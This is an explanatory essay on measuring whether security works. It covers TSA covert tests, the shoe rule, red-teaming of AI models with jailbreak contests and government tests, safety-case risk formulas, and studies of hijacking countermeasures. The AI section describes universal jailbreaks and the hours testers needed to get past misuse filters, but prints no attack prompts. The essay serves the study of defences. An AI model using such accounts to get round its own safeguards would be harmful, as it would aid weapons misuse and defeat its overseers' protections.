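Covert tests sometimes led to changes. In early 2016 Security Operations analyzed its test results and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of objects. TSA then piloted a procedure in which passengers took electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. Screeners detected more threats during the pilot, and TSA adopted the procedure nationwide. Passengers could see it as just for show, but it had better evidence behind it than many other screening procedures.

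### The shoe rule

Making passengers take off their shoes was the usual example of security theater. The rule followed Richard Reid's attempt in December 2001 to detonate explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami, although TSA did not apply it to everyone until 2006. DHS, under Secretary Kristi Noem, dropped the rule on July 8, 2025. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*, DHS said the change would shorten waits and "increase hospitality", and that new technology and other layers of security would keep security at the same level.

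The inspector general's office then ran covert tests and issued an urgent warning about a problem it found. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office, dates the warning to August 26, seven weeks after the change. Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, cited press reports that some of TSA's full-body scanners could not scan shoes and that the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, believed the new policy had inadvertently created a weakness.

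CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people: three members of Congress, seven DHS employees, two from the inspector general's office and one from the Executive Office of the President. No TSA leaders were on the list, though TSA would have to make any repairs. Cuffari wrote that from September 18 the restriction prevented his office from discussing the substance of the audit with TSA.

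He issued the final report on November 1, and TSA had 90 days to respond. Noem told lawmakers under oath that all of the recommendations had already been implemented. On March 4, 2026, Cuffari wrote that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this, and later that month the recommendations were still "open and unresolved". According to Duckworth, Ha Nguyen McNeill, TSA's acting head, had testified that she read the report in November and agreed with it. She may have read a version without the secret finding, which would make her testimony consistent with the restriction, but that is a guess.

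DHS and TSA called the inspector general's account misleading. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* (2026) reported their claims that they had taken all the recommended steps and that more than 1,000 covert tests showed airports were no less safe. The article gives no detection rate for those tests, so readers can't tell how many the screeners failed.

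Noem has since left office. On April 3 Duckworth demanded that TSA restore the old rule and wrote that the agency had still not sent its required response. By September, however, TSA was considering relaxing more of its post-9/11 rules, according to *TSA considers easing some airport security rules 25 years after 9/11* (Hirasuna, 2026).

The audit weakens the case for calling shoe removal pure theater, since the rule sent shoes through an X-ray machine, covering something that some body scanners missed. It does not establish that the rule was effective, which would depend on how often X-ray operators recognized a bomb in a shoe and whether anyone was still planning to use one. PreCheck passengers had also kept their shoes on for years, so an attacker who qualified for those lanes could already avoid the rule.

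### Guns found and guns missed

TSA keeps covert test results secret but publishes the number of guns its officers find. In 2024 they found 6,678, about 94% of them loaded. The count rose from 2,212 in 2014 to 2,653 in 2015, which was then a record, in the same year that testers were getting almost everything through screening.

Like a ban total, the number of weapons found at a checkpoint depends on both how many passengers bring and what share screeners catch. Screeners could find more weapons at a checkpoint where passengers bring 1,000 than at one where they bring 50, even if they catch a smaller share.

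| | Weapons brought | Found | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Checkpoint B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Checkpoint A wins on the count, though it lets through 95 times as many weapons.

By the same arithmetic, the 2024 total is almost impossible to interpret. If screeners found 80% of the guns, passengers brought about 8,300. If they found 5%, passengers brought more than 130,000. Screeners probably find a much larger share of guns than the 2015 tests suggest, because many travelers say they forgot the gun was in their bag, and a forgotten gun is easier to see than a bomb that a tester has hidden. For the same reason, the total mostly reflects careless gun owners. Finding their guns may prevent accidents and fights on board, but it is weak evidence that screeners would stop a terrorist.

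### Planted images and rare targets

Airport screeners can also be tested without undercover passengers. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When screeners spot the threat, they press a button and the system tells them it was artificial. The system also tells them when they miss one, and it records each answer. An AI company could do something similar with planted accounts.

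This produces far more trials than covert testing, at little cost. But it tests only whether X-ray operators spot the threats in the image library. It would not have tested the pat-down that missed the bomb on the tester's back.

Planted images also address people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered display. When half of the displays contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one display in ten had a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did, which is still far more often than real bags contain bombs. The displays were equally hard to read in each condition, but people who seldom found anything became quicker to answer that nothing was there.

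Some of these errors may come from pressing the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that allowing corrections did not restore performance on more complicated images that resembled luggage. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained TSA officers, who detected a larger share of threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. The officers did better on rare threats after a short session with many threats and immediate feedback, which is roughly what planted images provide during a shift.

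The effect is another reason to distrust the local covert tests. A screener who recognizes the test bag knows a threat is coming, and so searches as if threats were common.

### What the tests leave out

A test of 70 attempts can reveal a very high failure rate, but it is too small to track gradual progress. An inspector general would need about 900 attempts in each round to show reliably that screeners' detection rate had risen from 80% to 85%. TSA's own offices can run that many, but they have an interest in the result, and GAO found that they have a poor record of keeping the tests secret.

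Classification prevents outsiders from checking any of this. Roth, who had no reason to protect TSA from criticism, called the secrecy justified because details of a failed test would help attackers. The shoe case shows the harm secrecy can do when it also excludes the people who could fix the problem. Publishing an overall rate after a year or two, without the test scenarios, would give attackers little help and let voters see whether screening was improving.

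Covert tests also cannot measure deterrence, because the testers always go through with the attempt. Suppose 100 people at each of two airports consider smuggling a weapon. The first airport catches half of those who try, but its checkpoint looks strict, so 80 people don't try and 10 of the other 20 get through. The second airport catches 80% of those who try, but its checkpoint looks lax, so 80 people try and 16 get through. The second airport would do better in a covert test, although more weapons get past it.

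## Tests of AI safeguards by people playing the attacker

AI companies also have people attack their defenses, which is called red-teaming. The US military used the term in the 1960s for teams that played the Soviet Union, and computer security later borrowed it. The company usually knows about the test, unlike the screeners in a covert airport test. The testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden requests in a subject, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it for many requests.

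### The charge of security theater

By early 2024, red-teaming had become a standard answer to worries about AI models, and a US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at what companies did under that name. They compared six exercises and reviewed 104 research papers. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and models that visitors attacked at the hacker conference DEF CON.

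The exercises differed in almost every respect. A few had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behavior in general. Experts chosen by the company worked with few limits, and two of their exercises lasted six or seven months. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. They tended to stick to the kinds of harmful output that were easy to produce, so harder risks could go untested.

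Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful output, and no company gave the full cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often described their fixes too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether they had worked.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to security theater, because it did more to reassure regulators than to solve a definite problem. They still saw some value in the practice, since in every case testers found harmful behavior that more systematic methods had missed. The researchers saw only what companies disclosed, and developers may have fixed the worst problems before release. But the fact that no release was blocked fits an incentive they described. A company's own staff may never recommend holding back a product, and outside testers who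 would recommend it lack the power to stop a release.

Since then, companies have run more tests, and some have made them more precise. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft's attacks on complete products and on the models inside them. Anthropic has run contests with fixed questions, cash prizes and a written definition of success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several companies before and after release.

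Some of the criticism still applies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming remains too narrowly focused on technical flaws in models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results depend on the testers, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. It adds that a test that finds no problem does not show that the risk is low.

### What a test can measure

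A pass-or-fail result is not very informative, because every safeguard eventually fails. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #173*, the Trump administration said in June 2026 that Anthropic's model Fable could come back online once the company had "fixed" one jailbreak. The blogger argued that no fix was possible, since a filter cannot cleanly separate the skill of writing secure code from the skill of attacking it. A rule that a model must have no known jailbreak would probably keep every model off the market.

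Testers can instead report the share of attempts that succeed. That figure is useful for comparing two filters on the same set of attacks, but it can make a filter look stronger than it is, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The expert time or money needed to defeat a safeguard is closer to what an attacker cares about, because they can compare it with the time the model would save or the money a crime would bring in. A filter that takes ten hours to defeat may stop a mildly curious teenager but not a criminal group.

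Both measures need to be paired with a third, the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly refuses, because a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first two. Developers usually publish the share of all traffic refused, which slightly overstates wrongful refusals because some of the refused requests are harmful.

### Contests with prizes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a filter that Anthropic had built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a firm that runs such contests, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

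No tester got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six at about the same detail. Testers did extract some harmful information. One report looked like a complete success until the researchers traced it to an error in how they had installed the filter. An attacker would also have benefited from that error, so it makes sense to test the whole system.

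The paper also reports that a later version of the filter raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The prototype that withstood the contest refused about 44% of traffic, which no company could impose on its customers. Sharma and colleagues tested the later version with automated attacks, and it blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without the filter. The paper therefore shows that a filter can be very hard to beat and that a filter can add few refusals, but the evidence for each comes from a different system.

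A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same system. Testers again tried to get answers to weapons questions, this time eight of them. The researchers counted a serious vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version of the filter | Attempts | Serious holes | Holes per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
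|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version also needed 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking it, and no one found a jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions.

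The gain in strength is less certain than it looks in the table, because one hole is very little data. If the final version and the previous generation had been equally weak, chance would have produced a gap at least this large in the final version's favor about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the prize structure between some of the tests.

The time needed to defeat a safeguard depends on whose hours are counted. Only one tester found a serious hole in the final version. That tester took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736. The total is a better guide to how long a typical person would need, and the 30 hours to how long a talented person would need.

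Contest results can also overstate how strong a filter is. No one in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the contest found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't sell the models it tests, so it has less reason than a developer to report good news. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The time rose about 40-fold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as going from minutes to several hours.

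That is a real improvement, but from a very low starting point. Forty times ten minutes is less than seven hours, so an expert could still get past the safeguards in a working day. The improvement also applies only to certain models and kinds of request, and protection varies between companies. Progress in blocking requests about biological weapons, where developers have concentrated their effort, is little evidence that a filter stops someone writing scam messages.

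### From hours to risk

A company cannot judge from any of these numbers whether its safeguards are good enough. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that red-teaming could measure how hard it was to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needed more research. A month later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to relate the two.

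A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One safety case concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer first has experts write harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Testers then try to get the system to answer them, and the developer records how long each tester spends getting past the safeguards.

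Bans complicate the test because testers who keep losing accounts can't get much done. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers keep their accounts, but tell them when they would have been banned and add time to their recorded total. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The developer then estimates risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. Annual risk is

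*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* with no AI assistant available and again with the guarded assistant. The difference between the two is the risk the assistant adds. To find *p* for the guarded assistant, the developer starts with the unguarded one and adds the time that testers needed to evade the safeguards. If a job takes *s* weeks with an unguarded model and evasion costs *E* weeks more, then

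*p*_guarded(*s* + *E*) = *p*_unguarded(*s*).

As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year attempt a crime. Sixty of them give up after 4 weeks, 30 after 12 weeks and 10 after 30 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's chance of success without an AI assistant, and 0.5 points with one that has no safeguards.

| Situation | Successful crimes a year | Added by the assistant |
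|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.90 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| Safeguards cost each person two weeks, once | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Safeguards make all the work take twice as long | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| Safeguards make all the work take five times as long | 0.90 | 0 |

A universal jailbreak resembles the third row because the attacker spends time on it only once. Two weeks is far longer than the 30 hours in Anthropic's contest, yet in this example it removes little more than a quarter of the added risk, because it hardly affects people with 30 weeks to spend. Safeguards that slow every request reduce the risk much more, which is why developers put so much effort into preventing universal jailbreaks.

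The estimate is good only if the test resembled real use, so the company has to argue in its safety case that the requests were representative, that the safeguards in the test were no stronger than the ones customers face, and that the testers were at least as skilled, equipped and motivated as the novices. Testing also continues after release, because people keep finding and sharing new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is heading for the company's limit, the company has a month to improve its safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough.

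Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, which leaves out deterrence and the possibility that an easy tool tempts more people to try. The method also suits only slow crimes that take many requests. It would have been little use against the sexualized images Grok produced, because a single request was enough to cause harm.

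The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a simpler procedure that the safety case builds on. A developer states which actions by which people its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and then decides whether all this is enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or check the evidence and suggests that developers publish a redacted version of their reasoning. This would help outsiders much more than a total number of bans, because they could dispute specific assumptions, such as that only 100 people a year will attempt misuse.

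### Uplift trials

A filter can remove only the uplift that a model gives, so even a strong filter on a harmless capability prevents no harm. Researchers measure uplift by randomly assigning people to attempt a task with either an AI model or only the internet, then comparing how many succeed. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill from those who don't.

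According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus from scratch as they were with the internet alone. The institute tested the protocols' feasibility in a real laboratory, which makes this better evidence than a written exam. But the increase could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, and the danger would be very different. Writing a workable protocol is also only one step toward making a weapon.

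This result makes strong filters on biology worth having. A trial could measure their effect by adding a third group that uses the guarded model. If 10% succeeded with the internet alone, 50% with an unguarded model and 20% with a guarded one, the filter would remove 30 of the 40 percentage points of uplift, leaving 10. This design would test both whether the capability is dangerous and whether the filter holds, which companies usually test separately.

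### Marginal risk

Supporters of the marginal risk argument say that a company or regulator should worry about the harm a model adds to what people can already do, not the total harm people could do with it. Otherwise, they say, companies and regulators would forbid chatbots from repeating information found in any library, which would annoy honest users without preventing harm.

By the same logic, the safety case subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, so its result depends heavily on what "without" means. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, people could commit 4.5 crimes a year in the example above even if the company withdrew its product, so by this measure its filter has no effect. The problem is a practical one because malicious users do combine several companies' models.

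Critics object that the baseline keeps rising. If ten companies in turn release models that each add 5% to the risk left by the one before, each company can say that its contribution is small, but the total risk has grown by 63%. Each can also defend weak safeguards by pointing to the others, although they would prevent a lot of harm if they all tightened their safeguards. The argument also assumes that attackers switch models easily, but some will give up, and others will lose time or settle for a worse model.

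Despite these objections, marginal risk can still be the right measure of a single company's effect, but they are reasons not to decide what an industry should do by that measure alone. A regulator could compare the risk when all companies have safeguards with the risk when none do, which avoids rewarding each company for its rivals' carelessness.

### A release that waited for a filter

In November 2026 Anthropic gave an example of what was missing from the six cases of 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause had already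 delayed some launches.

The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), drew more attention for another decision, to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks. News coverage tended to treat the training delay and the release pause as one decision, but the delay was about security and alignment in general, while the pause depended on how well one kind of safeguard performed.

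The pause is a better signal than the total number of bans, because a company that cared only about appearances would be reluctant to give up sales of a finished product. But the announcement may have made up for the lost sales. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 7% when the market opened afterward. Investors were reacting to the whole essay and perhaps to other news, so we can't tell from the rise what the pause itself was worth.

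Amodei's sentence doesn't specify the standard or how far the classifiers fell short of it. They might have missed too many attacks, or they might have refused too many harmless requests, which would be as much a commercial problem as a safety one. If Anthropic published the standard, the failing test results and the later passing ones, outsiders could check whether the classifiers' quality decided the release date.

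### What the testers cannot tell

Most of the detailed figures come from companies testing their own products. Anthropic's researchers, for example, chose the participants, wrote the questions and decided what counted as a serious flaw. Some developers have recognized the problem. Google DeepMind recommends keeping testers separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots. Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, including the research groups METR and SecureBio, with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". They will see more than a contestant can, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

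Limits on skill and money also matter. A $15,000 prize attracts people for whom that is good pay, but anyone who could sell a jailbreak for more, or wants to use it, has no reason to enter. The safety case covers novices with less than $30,000, so it isn't evidence about a government's weapons program. Google DeepMind tries to compensate by giving its testers advantages that real attackers lack, but nobody knows how large those advantages need to be.

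The biggest gap is knowledge of real attackers. To estimate risk from the hours testers spend, a developer must know how many people try to cause a given harm and how long they persist. For biological weapons, there are too few known attempts to estimate either, so the numbers come from expert judgment. Fraud has many real attackers, but Anthropic's contests covered only weapons.

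## Studies of what happened after visible security was added

Testers who play the attacker can measure how often a defense fails, but not how it changes what real offenders do. Researchers can study those changes when the harm is recorded. For example, airlines report hijackings and drivers report stolen cars, so economists and criminologists can compare what happened after a new security measure with an estimate of what would have happened without it.

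### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

The simplest method is to compare harm before and after the measure. This tends to make security look more effective than it is, because governments usually add it when a problem is at its worst. If a city doubles its patrols after its worst month for burglary on record, the next month will probably be better even if the extra patrols have no effect. A time series covers many periods before and after the measure, so researchers can see the earlier trend and check whether it changed when the measure arrived. They can still wrongly credit the measure with the effect of something else that happened at the same time.

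A comparison place helps with that problem. Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 70 a month in a district that gets guards, and from 100 to 88 in a similar district that does not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(70 − 100) − (88 − 100) = −18.

This comparison assumes that thefts in the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that thieves did not move from the guarded district to the second. If they did, the second district's figure is too high and the comparison overstates the guards' effect.

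A randomized trial assigns the measure to places by lottery, so the places with and without it differ only by chance. This is the strongest design, but it needs many places and an authority willing to withhold the measure from some of them, and no one studying airport security has had both.

### Metal detectors

Hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American airliners between 1968 and 1972. From January 5, 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and their carry-on bags for weapons, and by the autumn of 1976 there had been only 11 more hijackings. These visible searches may have caused the drop, but other changes may have contributed. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, long the hijackers' favorite destination, agreed to extradite or punish them. Courts had begun giving hijackers sentences that averaged almost 30 years. Hijacking may also have been a fad that was about to pass.

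In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), Landes tried to separate these explanations. He used data from the years up to 1972 to estimate how the number of hijackings responded to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then used that relationship to estimate how many hijackings would have happened later if mandatory screening had not been introduced and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. His estimate was 41 to 60 more hijackings than actually took place.

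To test the fad explanation, Landes looked at hijackings in other countries. If hijackings had fallen because a worldwide fad ended, American arrests and sentences should have appeared to reduce foreign hijackings as much as American ones, but they had no significant effect on the foreign figures. Allowing for a fad brought his estimate toward the lower end of the range but did not remove the effect.

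Screening added about $194 million to security costs over the period, in 1974 dollars. That is $3.2 million to $4.7 million for each hijacking prevented, or as much as $9.25 million if the treaty with Cuba also prevented some hijackings. Landes left out the time passengers spent waiting. He calculated that screening was worth its price if being hijacked was as bad for the average passenger as losing between $77,000 and $219,000.

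These figures count only hijackings. Terrorists who can no longer get a gun onto a plane may take hostages elsewhere, and Enders and Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), set out to measure how often they did. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and modeled the different kinds of attack together. In a simplified version with two kinds, the equation for hijackings is

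*H*ₜ = *a* + *bH*ₜ₋₁ + *cK*ₜ₋₁ + *mD*ₜ + *e*ₜ,

where *H* is the number of hijackings in a quarter, *K* is the number of other hostage-takings, *D* is 0 before January 1973 and 1 afterward, and *e* is chance variation. The coefficient *m* estimates the immediate effect of the metal detectors. A second equation does the same for other hostage-takings, and there *m* estimates displacement.

*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. The additional attacks outnumbered the hijackings prevented. Some were also deadlier, since kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023).

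Sandler writes that after the US government fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers who had left the protected compounds increased.

The displacement estimates are weaker evidence than the fall in hijackings. Airports around the world installed detectors shortly after American ones, so researchers had no good place to use as a comparison. Kidnapping and assassination might have increased in the 1970s anyway, as new militant groups formed and older ones grew. But Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that hijackings and other hostage-takings often moved in opposite directions between 1968 and 1990, as one would expect if terrorists treated them as substitutes.

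Displacement also depends on what the offenders want. In 1969, 96% of the people who hijacked American planes were trying to reach Cuba. Assassinating a diplomat would not have got them there, so metal detectors probably prevented crimes like theirs rather than displacing them. A militant group that wants publicity, ransom or the release of prisoners can pursue those goals through other crimes.

The metal detectors also lost some of their effect. Some hijackers later smuggled plastic guns aboard. Around 1980, others seized flights on the American East Coast by threatening to set fire to bottles of liquid that they said was flammable.

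### Seven studies out of 20,000

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) is a systematic review published by the Campbell Collaboration, a research network. Such reviews search for every study of a question and combine those that meet a set standard. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley found more than 20,000 works on terrorism, but only seven evaluated a counterterrorism measure with at least moderate rigor. Landes's study and Enders and Sandler's were among the seven.

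On average, the studies of airport screening found 6.3 fewer hijackings per period (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 8.8) and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds (3.7 to 9.8). The net change was about one fewer attack, which was not statistically significant. Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats had no significant effect overall. After the American air raid on Libya in 1986, a very visible response, attacks rose by about 15 in the short run, though many of the additional incidents were threats or attacks without casualties.

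The averages are less precise than they look. Lum and colleagues call them illustrative because they combine monthly with quarterly data, and hijackings with counts of attacks that killed or wounded people. Five of the seven studies used versions of the same chronology of terrorism, and Enders and Sandler co-wrote three, so there were far fewer than seven independent tests. A net change near zero in the number of attacks is also weak evidence of how much harm changed, because the kidnapping of one businessman and the hijacking of a plane with 150 people aboard each count as one attack.

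A security measure can still look effective if only the harm it targets is counted. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention practices, lists airport screening as "Promising" because it reduced hijackings. The same page mentions the increase in other attacks and the lack of a significant net effect, but the rating alone doesn't show either. The page also warns that the studies don't cover measures introduced since 2001.

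### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Hijackings of American airliners have been too rare since 2001 for another time-series study, so analysts have turned to calculations based on assumed inputs. *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) compared reinforced cockpit doors, which airlines had to install by April 2003, with the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed plainclothes officers on some flights. Both were meant to prevent a repeat of the September 11 attacks.

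They assumed that without the new security, terrorists would repeat September 11 once every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. They credited measures before boarding, such as intelligence and screening, with removing half of that risk. They divided the other half equally among cockpit doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals, at 16.7% each. But marshals rode on perhaps one flight in ten, so they reduced the marshals' share to 1.67%.

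On those assumptions the doors save 50 lives a year for $40 million, or $800,000 a life. The marshals save five lives for $900 million, or $180 million a life. American regulators generally accept costs of $1 million to $10 million for each life saved.

The equal division among the three defenses and the rate of one attack every ten years are both guesses. The doors would be cost-effective even if both guesses were far off. If an attack like September 11 happened once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved. The marshals would not be cost-effective even on generous assumptions. If no other defense worked and marshals stopped every hijacking on the flights they rode, they would still cost $30 million per life saved.

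Lives are not the only loss, and nobody knows the rate of attacks. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, therefore turned the calculation around. If *p* is the number of attacks a year, *L* the loss from one attack, *r* the share of the risk that a measure removes and *C* its yearly cost, then

net benefit = *p* × *L* × *r* − *C*.

The measure breaks even when *p* = *C* / (*L* × *r*), and officials can then ask whether attacks are likely to be that frequent. Stewart and Mueller put *L* at $50 billion, which is between the $10 billion cost of an attack like the one on the Pentagon and $100 billion, half the total cost of September 11.

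| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier in front of the cockpit door | $13.5 million | 5% | One in about 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | One in about 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |

The marshals' share is small because they come after many other defenses. Stewart and Mueller assumed that each of 11 checks before boarding had a 10% chance of stopping a plot, passengers 5%, the crew 10%, other police officers on board 1% and the cockpit door 75%. Multiplying the chances of getting past each of these defenses leaves 6.6% of plots. Marshals on one flight in ten would stop a tenth of those, or about 0.7% of all plots, which the table rounds up to 1%.

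The break-even rate of 2.4 a year therefore refers to plots that would succeed if none of these defenses existed. Counting only plots that would get past everything except a marshal, the service breaks even at about one every four years. That rate sounds much more plausible, but it still assumes that a $50 billion disaster would happen every four years without marshals.

Critics object that the formula assumes a fixed attack rate, as it might for floods, when terrorists can study the defenses and adapt. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are neither very intelligent nor very adaptable, and that their choice of targets often looks random to outsiders. This fairly describes many failed plots, but it is a poor reason to rule out the rare competent group that would cause most of the loss.

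Deterrence is another disputed input. Because marshals travel in plain clothes, a hijacker has to guess whether one is aboard. If hijackers guess too high, marshals deter more people than would be expected from their numbers. Stewart and Mueller allowed for this by raising the marshals' chance of foiling a hijacking from 10% to 25%, which increased the estimated risk reduction to only 1.7%. Marshals had made dozens of arrests by then, none related to terrorism. Arrest figures can't settle whether marshals deter hijackers, because a deterred hijacker would not appear in them.

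The case for the doors is also incomplete, because they can keep out rescuers as well as hijackers. In March 2015 the copilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Stewart and Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors save that many lives in the United States every three years. Rules that require two people in the cockpit reduce the danger but do not remove it.

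These estimates do not measure what the doors or the marshals have done. The comparison between the two is still more reliable than either estimate alone, because the doors come out ahead by a factor of more than 200 and most of the disputed inputs would shift both results in the same direction.

### Behavior detection officers

Starting in 2007, TSA also stationed officers at checkpoints to look for passengers whose behavior suggested stress, fear or deception and select them for additional screening. GAO reported that the agency had spent about $900 million on the program by November 2013.

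Too few terrorists passed through checkpoints to study the program's outcomes, but auditors could still check whether its method was sound. GAO looked at four reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection over 60 years. In those studies, people who used behavior to judge whether someone was lying did as well as chance or slightly better. If the officers could not tell liars from nervous travelers, the program could catch few terrorists except by luck, though it might deter some who believed it worked.

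In 2011, the Department of Homeland Security tried to validate the program by comparing it with random selection. This is a sensible design if the people searching passengers don't know how each one was chosen. But GAO found that flaws in the study's methods limited its usefulness. GAO also found that officers' rates of referring passengers for more screening varied in ways that raised doubts about the behavioral signs, since officers should have applied objective signs more consistently.

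TSA shortened and revised its list of signs. In 2017 GAO examined the 178 sources TSA cited for the new list and found valid evidence for only 8 of its 36 indicators. Most of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces and similar material. TSA had therefore run the program for a decade without good evidence that it worked, although some of the unsupported indicators may still have been useful.

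### Police patrols

Police patrols are the best-tested form of visible enforcement, because crime is common and police departments have been willing to experiment. In the first large trial, which began in October 1972, the police in Kansas City, Missouri, divided 15 patrol beats into three groups of five. Police cars entered one group only to answer calls, patrolled another as usual, and patrolled the third in two to three times the usual numbers. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling et al., 1974) found no significant differences in crime or in residents' fear of it after a year, and most residents had not noticed the change.

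With only five beats in each group, the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. Police cars also still answered calls in the beats without patrols, so they remained visible there. The trial is better evidence that a few extra cars spread over a large area make little difference than that police make no difference.

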